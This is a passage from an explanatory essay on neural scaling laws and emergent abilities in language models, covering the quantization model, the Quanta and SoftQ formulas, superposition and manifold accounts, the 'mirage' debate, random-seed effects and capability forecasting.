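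Another difficulty is that these exponents don't all describe the same quantity. In the theory, α describes how the reducible loss falls, which is the loss above the minimum that any model could reach. The Chinchilla formula also separates out an estimate of that minimum. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, and the Pythia exponent also describes the average loss without subtracting that minimum.

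A power law fitted to the total loss can have a much smaller exponent than one fitted to the reducible loss. Suppose the unavoidable loss is 1.7, the reducible loss is 0.5, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.34. Doubling the parameters lowers the reducible loss from 0.5 to about 0.395, but the total only falls from 2.2 to 2.095, which gives an exponent of about 0.07. An exponent near 0.08 for the total loss is therefore compatible with a much larger α, and we can't infer the frequencies of skills directly from it.

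### Grouping tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta in a trained model. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions. The researchers measured the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens, then used a standard clustering method to group tokens whose gradients had small angles between them.

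This takes a lot of computation, so of the Pythia models, they applied it only to the smallest. They picked 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability of over 90 per cent, excluding many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. They sorted these tokens into 400 clusters, many of which had a recognisable theme. In one cluster, the tokens were different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. For a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of opening quotation marks after phrases such as "her mom said".

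Most clusters contained predictions of the same token, but the researchers found that the predictions in these clusters usually shared a reason too. Not every cluster made sense. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if it were monogenic, which the researchers consider unrealistic for most tokens. They chose tokens the model already predicted well partly because they expected more of these to be monogenic.

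If quanta have power-law frequencies, cluster sizes should follow a power law too. With an α of 0.083, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −1.083. The researchers made such plots for many numbers of clusters and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. They got −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

The agreement is weak evidence. When the researchers tried the method on the parity tasks, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, they measured about −1.1. Some of the curves for language also did not look like clean power laws. The predicted slope of −1.083 is doubtful too. If α is closer to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, the predicted slope should be −1.34, which is nearer to the measured −1.24.

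An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope leaves α almost undetermined. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44. To halve its reducible loss, a network has to learn about five times as many quanta if α is 0.44, and about 33 million times as many if α is 0.04.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for shared steps over the course of training instead of across model sizes. Their method deals with polygenic tokens by splitting up the loss on each one. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each parameter, and any such movement is a sum of movements in separate directions. For a direction b, the change in the loss on a token x between training steps t and t+1 is approximately

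[b · ∇L(x)] × [b · (θ(t+1) − θ(t))]

where θ is the list of parameters and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the token's loss. The first factor is the slope of the loss in direction b, and the second is how far the network moved in that direction. (The researchers add a correction for curvature.) They chose directions in which the loss curved most strongly, at many points in training, and dropped those that did not lower the average loss overall. For each direction, they then clustered tokens whose loss had changed at similar times.

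The first test used a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 345 + 267, the middle digit of the answer depends on adding 4 and 6 and on carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not carrying. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction before clustering raised that figure to 97 per cent. About 36 per cent of the clusters from the split loss had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters from the ordinary loss.

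The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss in the cluster's direction dropped suddenly, while the total loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

These results support the idea that a smooth average can hide many sudden changes, and they partly answer the epicycle objection, because many tokens change together. But a jump along one direction is not necessarily a jump in ability. The parts of a token's loss add up to roughly its total loss, so if the total is smooth, either other parts offset the jump or it was too small to notice. Showing that the jump marks a new skill would require undoing the movement along that direction and checking that the model loses the skill.

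One result also fits poorly with the quantization model, in which learning a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that use it and leaves the loss on other tokens unchanged. Along some directions, the loss on one cluster fell when the loss on another rose. Along one of these, the loss fell for nouns that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", when it rose for similar nouns in lists, and vice versa. The decreases were generally larger than the increases, but progress on one construction still came partly at the expense of the other.

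Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a concept the model either knows or doesn't, with little in between. In modular addition, though, the loss fell suddenly long after the circuit had begun to form. Kangaslahti and colleagues also followed small models through training, which doesn't directly show whether a larger model has more skills than a smaller one.

### A joint law for parameters and data

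Michaud's January 2026 essay derives how many quanta a network can learn when parameters are scarce and when data are scarce. *Olmo Hybrid* arrived at the same two limits independently. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* joins them in one formula, the Quanta law:

L(N, U) = E + [A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α))]^α

Here N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different training tokens. A, B, α and E are fitted constants, with E the unavoidable loss. When either N or U is unlimited, the formula reduces to the original theory's power law for the other.

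The Chinchilla formula, by contrast, adds separate terms for parameters and data. It therefore predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. To test this, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens, making many passes through the data and choosing the best training settings for each of the 20 combinations. The extra data lowered the loss more for larger models, as one would expect if a small model lacks the capacity to store what it could learn from that data.

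The researchers also propose an extension, SoftQ:

L(N, U) = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

The extra constant ρ controls how sharply the limit switches from parameters to data. With ρ = 1, the formula is the Quanta law. As ρ grows, the formula approaches Michaud and colleagues' original assumption that only the scarcer resource matters. The table gives each formula's typical error in loss. To test the formulas on held-out runs, the researchers fitted them to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss of the five runs with 400 million.

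| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Held-out runs | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has about half the error of the Chinchilla formula, uses one fewer constant, and predicts runs that were not used to fit it. This is the theory's best quantitative result on language models so far. But other theories could also imply that small models benefit less from extra data, so the result is stronger evidence for formulas that couple model size and data than for quanta in particular.

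The fitted constants are also hard to interpret as facts about skills. SoftQ's α is 0.14 for the researchers' own runs and 0.59 for those by Kim and colleagues, although both used web text from the same collection, DCLM. If α measured how quickly skills become rarer in that text, the two values should be similar. The estimates of the unavoidable loss also differ, at 0.31 and 2.44. A perfect model would give the right token a typical probability of 73 per cent under the first estimate and 9 per cent under the second. When the researchers left out the 400-million-token runs, the estimate fell almost to zero, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

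Both formulas also assume the relation between the two exponents. A good fit gives that relation some support, but the exponents could not vary separately in the fit. And the tests cover only small models trained on the same text up to 64 times, which is far from how companies train their largest models.

### Finer approximation of a smooth function

A power law can also arise without any separate skills. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as an approximation to a smooth function. Each real input consists of many numbers, but inputs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a surface of some lower dimension, d. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into roughly N cells and fit a simple function in each.

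The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece in each cell, the error is proportional to the square of the width, because that is how far a curve departs from a straight line over a short distance. A loss that depends on the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells therefore lowers the loss by a factor of 16, but takes 2^d times as many parameters. With d = 12, that is 4,096 times as many, and the exponent is 1/3. More examples also cover the surface more finely, so we would expect the same exponent for data. The 2024 refit of Chinchilla, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, is closer to this prediction than to the quantization model's.

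Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory most directly on small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent. They also examined image classifiers and GPT-type language models. Text has no obvious dimension, so for language the dimension d has to be estimated from a model's activations. The uncertainty about the exponent also makes the d implied by the theory uncertain. An exponent of 0.083 would imply that d is about 48, and 0.34 would imply about 12.

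If this account were right for language, a larger network would make finer distinctions everywhere rather than gain skills that the smaller network lacked entirely. Its loss would fall gradually on most tokens, and researchers would find units that each handle a small range of similar inputs, with more and narrower ranges in larger networks. The gradual improvement on most Pythia tokens fits this account better than it fits a theory of single quanta, but the sharp drops, if they are genuine, do not.

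The number of dimensions that matters, d, may depend on circuits. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when a function is a chain of simple steps, d may be the largest number of inputs to any one step. For example, a sum of fifty numbers has fifty inputs, but adding them one at a time takes only two inputs per step. A network that had found such steps could improve much faster with size than one that approximated the whole function at once. The smooth part of the theory would then apply within a circuit, as each step became more accurate.

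### Less interference in wider models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the gains from width to reduced interference between features in superposition. The paper starts from the observation that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

Their toy model receives a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, compresses the list into a vector with m dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct the list from that vector. It has no attention and does not predict text. The researchers gave the features different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting the strength of weight decay.

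With little superposition, the model represented roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the others, so its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If feature k has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss falls as m^−α, but if the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either. The power law is the same as the quantization model's, with features in place of quanta and width in place of the number of quanta learned.

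With strong superposition, the model represented every feature, and its errors came from overlap between their vectors. When feature j is active, the reconstruction of feature i picks up an error proportional to the dot product of their vectors, and the loss depends on the square of that error. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m, halving when m doubles. In the experiments it did so even when the feature frequencies fell exponentially or linearly. The exponent depended on the frequencies only when they fell steeply, rising to about 2α for an α well above 0.5.

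To compare this with the usual scaling laws, we need to convert the model's width, m, into its number of parameters, N. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices whose dimensions both grow with m, so N is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and a loss proportional to 1/m gives an exponent of 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. Liu and colleagues also report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and that their loss falls roughly as 1/m.

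The match is encouraging but partly circumstantial, because larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as more width, and the extra depth might account for some of the improvement. The explanation also covers only the loss that comes from imperfect representation, not what the layers do with the features.

This account predicts that a narrow model already has the features of a wide one, with more overlap between them. Researchers could test this by finding a rare feature in a wide model and looking for it in a narrow one. The feature should often be absent if the quantization model is right, but present and noisy if interference is the main limit, with squared overlaps that shrink in proportion to 1/m. These predictions partly overlap, because even with strong superposition, wider toy models represented more features strongly, and frequent features were the most likely to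 be represented this way.

### Averaging over copies

Liu and Tegmark's work on width and the 2026 study of depth both attribute the gains from size to averaging. Error falls as 1/width in the first and roughly as 1/depth in the second. If width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, both results also give an exponent of 1/3 for parameters. We therefore can't tell from the exponent whether a model improves through averaging or reduced interference.

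Examining the inside of the network can show whether averaging is why larger models perform better. If it is, a larger model should contain more components that do the same job at the same time but make different errors. Removing one should make answers slightly worse on many inputs without removing any ability. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models should also give much of the benefit of a larger one.

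The extra heads that larger Pythia models use for the same simple tasks might be such copies, but errors average out only if every copy contributes in the intact network. Backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small's name circuit, make a model robust without averaging out its errors. Counting copies therefore requires measuring what each head contributes before removing any.

### Can the explanations be combined?

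A network could learn new skills, represent all its skills with less interference, and average over copies of the circuits that carry them out. Its reducible loss might then be a sum such as

a × N^(−α) + c × N^(−1/3)

where the first term comes from skills the network lacks, and the second from errors in those it has. At large sizes, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. Suppose the two terms start out equal and α is 0.08. After a thousandfold increase in parameters, the first term has fallen to 58 per cent of its original value and the second to 10 per cent, so missing skills account for 85 per cent of what remains. If α is instead close to 1/3, the two terms shrink together and the loss curve can't separate them. The reason for a model's improvement may thus depend on its size as well as on the theory.

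*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive both quanta and smooth approximation from one model of data. It uses percolation theory, which studies how clusters form as more neighbouring points become connected. Near a critical threshold, the sizes of the clusters follow a power law, and Brill relates these clusters to separate subtasks, as in the quantization model. In another regime, a single cluster dominates, and learning the task resembles approximating a function on one surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

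Whether a task consists of separate skills would then be a matter of degree. Arithmetic, for example, might divide into skills more cleanly than judging the tone of a sentence does. Brill tested the theory on data from percolation simulations and suggested how to apply it to language, but has not shown which regime describes ordinary text.

Changing the training data could distinguish between the accounts better than another fit to existing loss curves. Researchers could train models of several sizes on mixtures of text in which rare skills are more or less common, and measure the exponent for each mixture. Under the quantization model, the exponent should follow the frequencies of the skills. If interference is the main limit, the exponent should stay roughly the same over a wide range of mixtures. Testing smooth approximation would instead require changing the number of independent ways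 in which the inputs vary.

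## Does the view predict sudden new abilities in larger models?

If circuits are all-or-nothing, the simplest prediction is that an ability appears suddenly, at the size where models first learn the circuit it needs. In the quantization model, where every quantum takes up C parameters, an ability that depends only on quantum k would be absent below about kC parameters and present in every larger model.

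Few useful abilities are that simple. Suppose someone asks a model when a train arrives if it leaves at 9.40 and takes 75 minutes. The model has to pick out the departure time and the duration, use the fact that an hour has 60 minutes, add with a carry and write the answer as a time. It may fail until it has learned the last of these skills, or it may improve a little with each one. A test also usually has many questions, which need different circuits.

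Suppose a network has learned a share s of a long list of quanta, and each question in a test needs m of them, chosen at random. The network can then answer a share of about s^m of the questions. If m is 1, the score rises in line with s. If m is 10, a network with half the quanta can answer only 0.1 per cent of the questions, and one with nine-tenths of them can answer 35 per cent. As s grows, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, although no single circuit causes the climb. The circuits view can therefore predict a jump, a late climb or a steady rise, depending on the task.

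### Abilities that appeared with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities. Typically, performance stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

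| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully when a question invites a common error | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

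The last row shows why people took the list as a reason to expect more surprises. GPT-3's developers had found that even their largest model did no better than chance on this task when given one example. They suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later managed the task at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability has a fixed threshold. Chinchilla did well on a selection of MMLU subjects with 70 billion parameters, while Gopher, trained with similar computing power but less data, needed 280 billion. In the quantization model, too, a network can fail to learn a quantum because it has seen too few examples, so the number of parameters alone would not determine the threshold.

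They also reported evidence that improvement began before the apparent jumps. On six tasks with such jumps, the loss on the right answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores were close to random. They recognised that a score without partial credit could hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options.

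### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers' choice of score had created many of the jumps. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N. The probability of getting one token right, and of getting a whole answer of L tokens right, are then

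p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^α) and success(N) = p(N)^L

where c and α are positive constants. The second formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false but consider a good enough approximation.

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate on a 30-token answer from about 4 per cent to about 74 per cent. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 3 to 0.3. Counting only perfect answers therefore makes the model appear to have learned the task, even when the count of wrong tokens is improving steadily.

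How abrupt this looks depends on how much scale the improvement takes. The table starts from a per-token accuracy of 0.90 and sets α to 0.34, Chinchilla's parameter exponent.

| Parameters, relative to the first model | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens out of 30 | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 6.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 52% |
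| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Under strict scoring, accuracy stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs, but the climb from 4 to 74 per cent takes a thousandfold increase in parameters. If accuracy rose that much between two models that differed only tenfold in size, loss on the task must have fallen much faster than loss on ordinary text usually does. A newly learned circuit could cause this, so the formula doesn't make the circuits explanation unnecessary.

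Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Earlier tests had been too small to tell a low success rate from zero.

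They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed jumps. Over 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under two scores. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one. They also created artificial jumps in image networks, for instance by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

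This is strong evidence that many published jumps are due more to the test than to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. They discuss the quantization model as a possible explanation for real ones, since a larger network is more likely to have learned every quantum that a task requires.

### Three circuits learned at three sizes

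Neither side examined the networks' internal workings. Wei and colleagues showed that scores on some tasks rose steeply, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that other ways of scoring the same answers gave smooth increases. Neither result settles whether the models learned in discrete steps. For example, a task might ask for the number of years, in Roman numerals, between two events in a passage. It needs one circuit to find the dates, one to subtract them and one to write Roman numerals. In this example, models learn the three circuits at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, respectively.

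| Parameters | Circuits learned | All-or-nothing score | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 billion | Find dates | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 billion | Find dates, subtract | 0 | 2/3 |
| 100 billion | Find dates, subtract, write Roman numerals | 1 | 1 |

All-or-nothing scoring shows one late jump, at 100 billion parameters, but only the Roman numerals were new at that size. Smaller models already had the other parts of the ability. Partial credit shows three steps, but only if the test asks for the dates and the subtraction separately. If the test combined hundreds of tasks like this one, each with circuits learned at different sizes, its average score would rise smoothly under either scoring system.

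A smooth score can therefore be an average over many discrete changes. This could be true of the arithmetic results, because counting wrong tokens averages over different digits, and over sums with and without carrying. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition, for example, averaging over the digits hid one of the phase changes. To tell whether the GPT-3 models learned in the same way, we would need results for individual digits from models of closely spaced sizes.

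A test score jumps when many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size. This is most likely when they all need the same circuit. Multiple-choice exams are a good candidate, because the model must match an option to its letter on every question. Lieberum and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not do this, even though it had learned some of the answers. Learning to choose the letter would improve scores in every subject at once. The jump would be real, but the new ability would be much narrower than knowledge of 57 subjects.

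### Combinations of skills

If many tasks need several skills at once, it matters how quickly a model learns to combine them. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive that speed from scaling laws without modelling the network or its training. They assume that text comes in short pieces, each of which takes k skills to understand. A model understands a piece if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. For example, a piece might describe officials who refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To know who "they" are, a reader needs grammar and some knowledge of officials and demonstrations.

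In this theory, skills are not all-or-nothing. A model's competence on a skill is the share of pieces requiring it whose questions the model answers correctly. The theory rests on three main assumptions:

- Each piece needs a random selection of skills.
- Errors on the questions closely track the reducible loss.
- The loss keeps following the scaling law.

Because the skills each piece needs are selected at random, a model that lacks many skills will make mistakes on many pieces. Suppose each piece needs eight skills. A model that lacked a fifth of all skills would have trouble with 83 per cent of the pieces, because only 0.8^8, or 17 per cent, would need none of the missing ones. A model that makes mistakes on only 10 per cent can't be missing that many. Arora and Goyal's basic theorem also covers partial competence. With these numbers, it guarantees that for at least 80 per cent of skills,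 the model makes mistakes on no more than about 31 per cent of the pieces that need that skill.

Joining pieces of text in pairs extends the result to combinations of skills. If a larger model makes mistakes on half as many pieces, a pair contains a mistake about as often as a single piece did for the smaller model. A pair needs 2k skills, which one can treat as k random pairs of skills. The earlier calculation then applies, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills.

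In the Chinchilla formula, increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss. The larger model should therefore handle pairs of skills as well as the original handled single skills. It should handle groups of four equally well after a hundredfold increase, and groups of eight after a thousandfold increase. These are lower bounds, so real models could do better.

The training data can't contain examples of all these combinations. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order, but Arora and Goyal's example model trains on only 10^13 tokens, so it would have to handle most combinations without having seen them. If skills correspond to circuits, this suggests that a larger model can gain many complex abilities by reusing circuits, without learning a new one for each combination.

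The theory predicts that abilities grow gradually. The ability to do a task that needs eight skills might seem to appear late, but only because competence on large combinations of skills lags behind competence on small ones. The theory's weakest assumption is probably that skills are selected at random, since real skills tend to occur together, as algebra and calculus do. A model could do well on familiar combinations while failing on strange ones. The guarantee also covers only text like the training data, and allows some skills to remain unlearned. Arora and Goyal say they can't predict how fast performance improves in a particular area, such as mathematics, because the scaling law describes the loss on all the text together.

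### Different seeds, different abilities

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. Each model's success may depend partly on luck, because a random seed determines its initial weights and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

In one task, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, more seeds succeeded and the successful models became more accurate. The most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures, but the share of successes had been rising gradually.

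Training only one model of each size can make a steady increase in the chance of success look like an ability appearing or disappearing. Suppose 40 per cent of random seeds produce a model with the ability at one size and 60 per cent do at the next. A researcher who compares one model of each size will see the ability appear 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and disappear 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The other 48 per cent of the time, both models will succeed or both will fail, so the researcher will see no change.

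The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured each answer's largest loss on a single token, which changes continuously with the model's predictions, so strict scoring didn't create them. The addition task did have a minimum size, however. No models did well until they had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the successful group appeared abruptly at that point. Most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained a single model of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

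To test language models without training dozens from scratch, they took a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions from MMLU. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10 per cent, some still scored close to zero, while others scored 25 per cent or more, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every model scored around that level or higher. A model three times the size succeeded with every seed at 10 per cent.

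The loss on the exam answers also had two clusters, while the loss on the training text had only one. An ability can therefore depend heavily on the seed even when the loss on the training text hardly does. But this experiment restarted only part of a trained model, and what varied was mostly the ability to use the answer format, so it's weaker evidence about how much luck matters when a large model is trained from scratch.

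In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. On sentences where the two rules disagree, models with three layers scored around 70 per cent and mostly followed neither rule consistently. The larger, six-layer models were more consistent. Most applied the correct rule every time, but some always applied the wrong one.

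The two separate groups fit the circuits hypothesis, since one would expect them if a network has either learned a skill or not. But the quantization model also assumes that well-trained networks learn quanta in the same order, and here networks of the same size learned different things from the same data. Differences between seeds also complicate Michaud and colleagues' proposal to test sharp drops in a token's loss by averaging over several training runs. An average can be smooth even if every run has a sharp drop, so the test should compare the individual runs.

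### How well have forecasts done?

Researchers can also try to forecast abilities without identifying any circuits. A common method is to measure how task scores depend on loss in smaller models, and then predict a larger model's score from its expected loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

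One reason is that loss doesn't fully determine how well a model performs on tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance. If loss is a sum over many skills, two models can have the same loss but different skills.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts task performance directly from the training budget instead of going through the loss, and finds that several popular benchmarks scale predictably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on a task from its earlier scores on that task and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage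 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

That accuracy is impressive, but average error is a poor guide to how well a method predicts new abilities. A forecast that was off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on one other would have an average error of just under 2 points. Forecasters also have little to extrapolate from when every model so far has scored at chance on a task. The loss on the right answers may already be falling, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict when the score would rise. The results on random seeds suggest that near a threshold, a useful forecast would give a probability of success instead of a single score.

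### What a forecast from circuits would need

In principle, the quantization model could predict an ability that no existing network has. Suppose researchers knew that a skill helps predict one token in a billion, and that a network needs about a thousand examples to learn it. The quantization model would then predict that networks learn the skill after training on about a trillion tokens, provided they have enough parameters to store it.

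To forecast a sudden new ability, researchers would need a list of the quanta that current models have not learned and how often each is used. They would also need to know how many parameters and examples each quantum requires, which other quanta it depends on, and which quanta the task needs. No such list exists for ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping tokens that a model already predicted well, which can only reveal what that model has learned. Studying a larger model could show what a smaller one lacked, but that would be too late to forecast the larger model's abilities.

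No one appears to have forecast a new ability of a large language model this way. The nearest attempt is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which predicts when a small model will learn to continue repeated text. Models do this with induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head, so the method treats the formation of that earlier head as a warning sign. Among 30 transformers that differed only in their random seeds, those that formed the previous-token head earlier also tended to learn induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of the training run.

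The researchers then fixed their rule and tested it on two new setups, a wider model and a different artificial language. Learning occurred within the predicted range in all 10 runs of one setup and 9 of 10 runs of the other. They also designed a language in which a previous-token head is useful on its own, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The head formed anyway, and the simple rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten. A rule that combined several signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms. So researchers can forecast an ability from its parts, at least within a single training run, if they already know what the parts are and how they fit together.

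## When does more scale fail to add an ability?

According to the quantization model, a larger network learns everything that a smaller one did, plus some skills that its training data use more rarely. It doesn't follow that any particular ability will arrive if the network keeps growing. For scale to add an ability, four conditions have to hold:

1. The training data use its circuit often enough.
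2. The network has room for the circuit after learning more frequently used ones.
3. The network has already learned whatever the circuit builds on.
4. No easier shortcut lowers the loss nearly as much.

The condition on frequency comes from the quantization model's limit on data, and the condition on room comes from its limit on parameters. The condition on prerequisites comes from theories in which learning one skill makes another easier. Shortcuts matter because a circuit's use frequency includes only the examples on which it helps prediction. If the network can already predict those examples another way, adding the circuit improves its predictions little.

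### How often the data use a skill

The skill in the earlier example helps with one token in a billion and takes 1,000 uses to learn, so a network needs a trillion tokens to learn it. In 100 billion tokens, the network would see only about 100 uses, and extra parameters wouldn't supply the other 900. If the skill came up a hundred times as often in the text, 10 billion tokens would be enough.

The network trains on 1,000 uses of the skill with either dataset, but the richer one contains less text that doesn't need the skill. If people have written only 300 passages that use it, filtering can't supply the rest, so someone has to produce more.

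Rare skills may also need more examples than common ones, which Minniti and colleagues allow for in their theory. If the number of examples needed for quantum k grows as k^δ, the data exponent falls from α/(1 + α) to α/(1 + α + δ). With α = 0.34 and δ = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes about 43 times as much data instead of 15. They did not test this case, since all the quanta in their scaling experiments had δ = 0.

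Some practitioners think that much of the apparent progress from scale is really progress in choosing data. They argue that a model trained on ordinary web text learns the style of forum posts and celebrity gossip long before it learns any advanced mathematics, because advanced mathematics is much rarer on the web. If developers include more mathematics in the training data, a much smaller model will learn it. This opinion is based on experience of training models rather than on measurements, but it is what the quantization model would predict.

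The same practitioners point out that how hard a skill is for people is a poor guide to when a model will learn it. A mathematical proof can be easier to predict than a blog post, which may be full of odd word choices and names that appear nowhere else. A falling average loss is also weak evidence that a model is getting better at what its developers care about, because most of the improvement may be on other kinds of text.

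### Room for rarer skills

If every quantum, or skill, takes up the same number of parameters, a network has room for a skill only if it also has room for all the more common ones. Data richer in that skill also help, by moving it up the frequency ranking. If the kth most common skill is used with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), using a skill a hundred times as often divides its rank by 100^(1/(α+1)), or about 31 if α is 0.34. A network with one thirty-first of the parameters could then learn it.

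However, a network with enough room to store a skill may still fail to learn it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to make small networks that recognise only even handwritten digits, with a required accuracy of 97 per cent. Networks trained from scratch, or trained to imitate a larger network, could not reliably reach this accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. But when the researchers started with 2,400 hidden neurons and gradually removed most of them, they could reliably reach it with fewer than 25. Some of a large network's parameters may therefore help it find a solution but be unnecessary afterwards.

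It may be hard to make room in a language model by deleting the circuits for unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a smaller model that only predicts Python code. They removed the neurons that seemed to matter least for Python, then trained the model further to recover lost performance. After a moderate amount of this training, it did no better than a model from which they had removed neurons at random. They found no clear division between Python and non-Python neurons. A more sophisticated way of choosing which neurons to remove might have worked better.

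### Skills that need other skills

The same researchers found a task that networks learned only when they also trained on simpler ones. Each of the four simple tasks was to compute the parity of a different set of four bits in a 64-bit string. The fifth task was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits. A network that has learned the simple tasks can solve the fifth by combining their four answers, which is like computing the parity of four bits instead of 16.

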